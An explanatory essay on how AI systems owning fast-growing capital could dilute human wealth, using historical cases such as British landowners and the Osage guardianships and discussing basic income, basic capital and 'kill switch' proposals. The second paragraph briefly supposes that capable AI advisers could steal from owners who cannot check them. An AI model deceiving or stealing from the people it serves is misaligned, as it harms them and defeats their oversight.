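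Shareholders can lose money to the people who run their company. Suppose a company worth $1,000 has 100 shares, and its managers sell 100 new ones to their friends for $2 each. The company is now worth $1,200, and each old share has fallen from $10 to $6. Fees reduce an owner's wealth more slowly. If a manager keeps one percentage point of a 5% annual return, the owner ends up with 38% less after fifty years than the full return would have given.

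Fraud is easiest when owners can't check what their advisers do. In the 1920s oil made the Osage of Oklahoma very rich, but local courts appointed white guardians to manage many Osage people's money. One official estimate was that the guardians had stolen at least $8 million by 1925. Officials tolerated so much of this theft that it was close to expropriation. People who relied on AI advisers far more capable than themselves would also struggle to tell good management from theft.

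### When someone else's capital grows faster

Dilution is a fall in an owner's share of total wealth even though nobody has taken their property. AI systems could dilute people's shares just by owning property themselves, if the law allowed it, or by controlling it through companies.

Suppose people own 99% of all capital and it grows at 5% a year, while AI systems own 1% and it grows at 20%.

| Years from now | People's wealth | AI systems' wealth | People's share |
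|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 263 | 38 | 87% |
| 34 | 520 | 492 | 51% |
| 50 | 1,135 | 9,100 | 11% |
| 69 | 2,869 | 290,742 | 1% |

The two are equal after about 34 years. After about 34 more years, people own only 1%, but they are 29 times richer than when they started.

The result is very different if people own some of the faster-growing capital. If they put 10% of their wealth into the same assets as the AI systems at the start and reinvest everything, their share never falls below about 91%. Even 1% would let them keep almost half. But people have to live on something, and if they spent four percentage points of the 20% return each year, the 10% investment would only delay when the shares become equal to about 68 years from now.

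The important question is why people would keep earning 5% when 20% was available. Ordinarily they would move their money, and the gap would close.

### What happened to landowners

Some writers on AI expect people to lose their economic dominance as Europe's landed aristocracies did. The aristocracies owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began, but on this view it was the wrong kind. The highest returns came from factories, mines and railways. Buying a share of everything that already existed wouldn't have helped, because much of the growth came from firms that didn't exist yet. Many of those firms needed little outside money, because an industrialist could borrow enough for one mill and pay for the next out of profits.

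Landlords also knew less about industry than about farming. They knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant nearly all the surplus as rent. They couldn't tell what a mill on the same site would earn, and competition with other landlords held the rent down anyway, so the mill owner kept most of the gain. AI systems could have an even larger advantage over human investors in knowing what a business will earn.

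The decline in farming's share of the British economy was enough to reduce landowners' share of national income without anyone taking their land. *Class Structure and Inequality during the Industrial Revolution* (Allen, 2017) uses accounts in which land earned 46% of English farm income. Farming, forestry and fishing produced about a third of Britain's national income in 1801 and about 6% in 1901. If landowners had received 46% of that income in both years, their rents would have fallen from about 15% of national income to under 3%.

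Landowners' personal fortunes held up much better than that. The historian W. D. Rubinstein estimated that landowners made up more than half of Britain's very richest men until about 1880. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) used the official valuations of hereditary peers' estates at death. It found that peers' average wealth did not fall during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, even relative to the rest of the country, although farmland lost more than half its value. Their wealth began to decline seriously only around the Second World War. By 2018, peers' estates had recovered to Victorian levels after adjusting for inflation, but not relative to other people's wealth.

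These figures are limited evidence because they leave out land held under family settlements, which was often the core of an estate, so they would miss much of the damage from falling land prices. Between the wars, newly ennobled businessmen, who were much richer than the old landed peers, also raised the average and hid a decline among the rest.

Those businessmen do support the aristocracy argument, since industry had produced larger fortunes than land. But the gap between new and old peers later disappeared, because the newcomers' families lost ground too. The richest 1% in Britain owned around 70% of the country's wealth before the First World War and less than 20% by the 1980s. The top tax rate on estates at death rose from 8% in 1894 to 80% after the Second World War. Taxes and postwar politics therefore seem to explain more of the peers' twentieth-century decline than competition from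 industrialists does.

Many landowners had moved into new assets early. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines, and the Marquess of Bute built docks at Cardiff. By 1896 a quarter of peers were company directors, though some were appointed only because their titles helped sell shares. The Grosvenor family is still among the richest in Britain because its fields became Mayfair and Belgravia. That took luck as well as judgement, and so did profiting from a new industry. Britons who bought railway shares at the peak in 1845 were right that railways would transform the country, but they had lost about two-thirds of their money by 1850.

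Richer owners tend to manage the move better. In 1876 Japan's government replaced the hereditary stipends of its samurai with bonds. Former lords received large bonds and put much of the money into a bank that financed railways. Ordinary samurai received small bonds that paid less than their stipends had, and inflation then reduced what that income could buy, as the price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880.

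British landowners also fared better than the many aristocrats elsewhere who lost their land in revolutions. Where nobody seized their property, landowners lost most of their share of the economy but often stayed rich. If the comparison holds, people could expect the same from AI systems that respected their property rights.

### Extreme inequality among people

Trammell and Patel assume that people will keep owning the capital, but they worry about which people will own it. They argue that, until now, capital has partly limited its own share of income. Machines need workers, so when the rich save more and buy machines, each extra machine earns less and wages rise. Once robots can do all the work, extra machines stay useful however many there are, and nearly all income goes to their owners.

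Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

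But people don't own the same mix of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house adds nothing to the production of robots or energy. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the bottom half own 1%. Firms also often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, and private firms now account for 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest an income Gini of perhaps 0.95, even if everyone then saved the same fraction and earned the same return.

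The rich usually save more and earn more, so the gap would keep growing. Suppose one family has $200,000 and another has $200 million, and both earn 20% a year. The first spends half of its return and the second spends a twentieth. After thirty years the first family is 17 times as rich as before, but the second has gone from 1,000 times as rich as the first to more than 10,000 times. With no wages to earn, the first family's descendants could hardly ever catch up.

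Poor countries would be stuck in a similar way. They have been catching up by giving underused workers better machines, which won't help once machines can run without workers. Only about 5% of the world's income comes from natural resources, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but critics have objected that the essay leaves several of them unstated. For the conclusion to hold, the Earth has to remain habitable. People have to keep owning most of the capital and invest it sensibly, even when AI systems understand the economy far better than they do. Everyone has to respect property claims indefinitely, even claims as large as a galaxy. The essay's remedies also require a human government that can collect taxes.

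Dilution threatens the second premise. Trammell and Patel argue that the world will end up belonging to whoever starts rich, saves almost everything, takes the right risks and can commit to doing so for a very long time. An AI system that owned property could do better than any family on every count except starting rich, because it wouldn't need to spend anything on food, housing or children. Trammell and Patel's reasoning therefore suggests that AI owners, if the law allowed them, would eventually overtake the richest people too.

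*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes an economy in which AI systems and people accumulate capital side by side. The AI systems respect people's property, but people's share still shrinks towards nothing. Inequality among people might even fall again, because the fastest-growing fortunes would no longer belong to people.

### Sharing the capital or the income

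Proposals for spreading the gains differ mainly in how much control they give people over the capital itself. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank them from least control to most. A basic income gives people only cash. A state wealth fund also gives the government votes as a shareholder. Basic capital gives people shares of their own. The most extreme version adds a "kill switch" that would let each owner stop or even destroy particular machines, much as workers can stop work by striking. Trammell and Ho admit that this sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous, but they use it to show how direct control could become.

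Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan from *AI 2040* under which governments would limit the number of robots and AI chips, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. The table shows what each proposal requires of a state that people still control.

| Proposal | What people receive | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Regular cash payments | Collect the tax and make every payment |
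| State wealth fund | Dividends or public services | Manage the shares and pass on what they earn |
| Permits for robots and chips | A share of the auction revenue | Enforce the limit, sell the permits and pay out |
| Basic capital | Shares of their own | Hand out the shares, then enforce shareholders' rights |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares and a way to stop machines | Install the switches, then leave them working |
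| Voluntary gifts from owners | Whatever the owners choose | Nothing, but the owners can stop giving |

Basic capital depends less on the state's continued goodwill than a basic income does, because dividends can reach people without passing through the government. But the state must first hand out the shares, so the proposal helps only if this happens while people still control the state.

A basic income fixed in dollars would soon become trivial relative to average income in a fast-growing economy. If it began at 12% of average income and the economy grew 20% a year, it would be under 2% after ten years. Basic capital would grow with the economy, but Growiec and colleagues warn that it would stop reducing inequality if people could sell their shares or accumulate other people's. A ban on selling would keep ownership widespread, though it would also prevent people from selling their shares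 in a failing company.

Raising the money is harder still. Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on the use of AI software to become nearly useless in the long run, because software is easy to copy and most income will go to the owners of scarce chips and robots. A tax on chips and robots could work, but their owners can build the next factory in another country. Trammell and Patel calculate that if all new investment moved from a high-tax country to a low-tax one, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade if capital earned 5% a year, or after a year if it earned 100%. So people would need to control several states that could agree on a tax. Land can't move, but a tax on natural resources couldn't raise more than they earn, which is now about 5% of income.

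### A small share of a huge economy

People might not need a large share to be well off. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 5% of its income would be five times the world's total income today. In the dilution example, people end up with 1% of all wealth and are still 29 times richer. Someone with a comfortable home, excellent medical care and no need to work might reasonably not care who owned the rest, except that that much wealth could also buy political power.

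Owners can keep all their property and still lose out if the prices of what they need rise faster than their income. Most manufactured goods should become very cheap, but land, energy and food may not, because AI systems could use the same land and energy for data centres, factories and solar panels. Suppose a household spends 30% of its income on food, energy and housing. If its income grows 5% a year and those prices rise 10% a year, buying the same amounts will take its whole income after about 26 years, even if that income could buy more and more of everything else.

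Dilution matters directly when supply is fixed, as it is for land. If people and AI systems spent the same fraction of their wealth on land, each group's share of the land would match its share of the wealth. If people together held 1% of the world's ice-free land, each person alive today would have about 160 square metres. Farmers now use about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person. People could outbid AI systems by spending a larger fraction of their wealth on land, or grow food in much less space, but being 29 times richer would not by itself guarantee them enough to eat.

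People have starved in a growing economy before because prices rose. In Bengal in 1943, wartime spending raised incomes in Calcutta, the price of rice more than tripled in about a year, and farm labourers' wages didn't keep up. Two to three million people died. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the food supply was not much smaller than in earlier years, and that most of the people who died couldn't afford food. Other scholars think the harvest was worse than he believed. The British authorities had also confiscated boats along the coast, but most of the victims starved without having any property seized.

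Growiec and colleagues think a human economy and an AI economy sharing one finite planet might conflict over energy, land and minerals, unless the AI economy were entirely in space. If it were, or if it lowered the price of energy and food faster than it used up land, a small share could be plenty for people. Governments could also reserve land and a supply of energy for people, if they could enforce this.

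People who already own land have some protection, because they don't have to sell, no matter how high the price goes. A house is a poor investment in a world of robots, but its owner can still live in it. Taxes could remove this protection. Suppose a farm earns $50,000 a year and is worth $10 million to someone who wants to build a data centre there. A 1% tax on its market value would be twice what the farm earns. American states already let many farmers pay tax on what their land is worth as a farm, which would solve the problem for them. Tenants would still have to pay the market rent.
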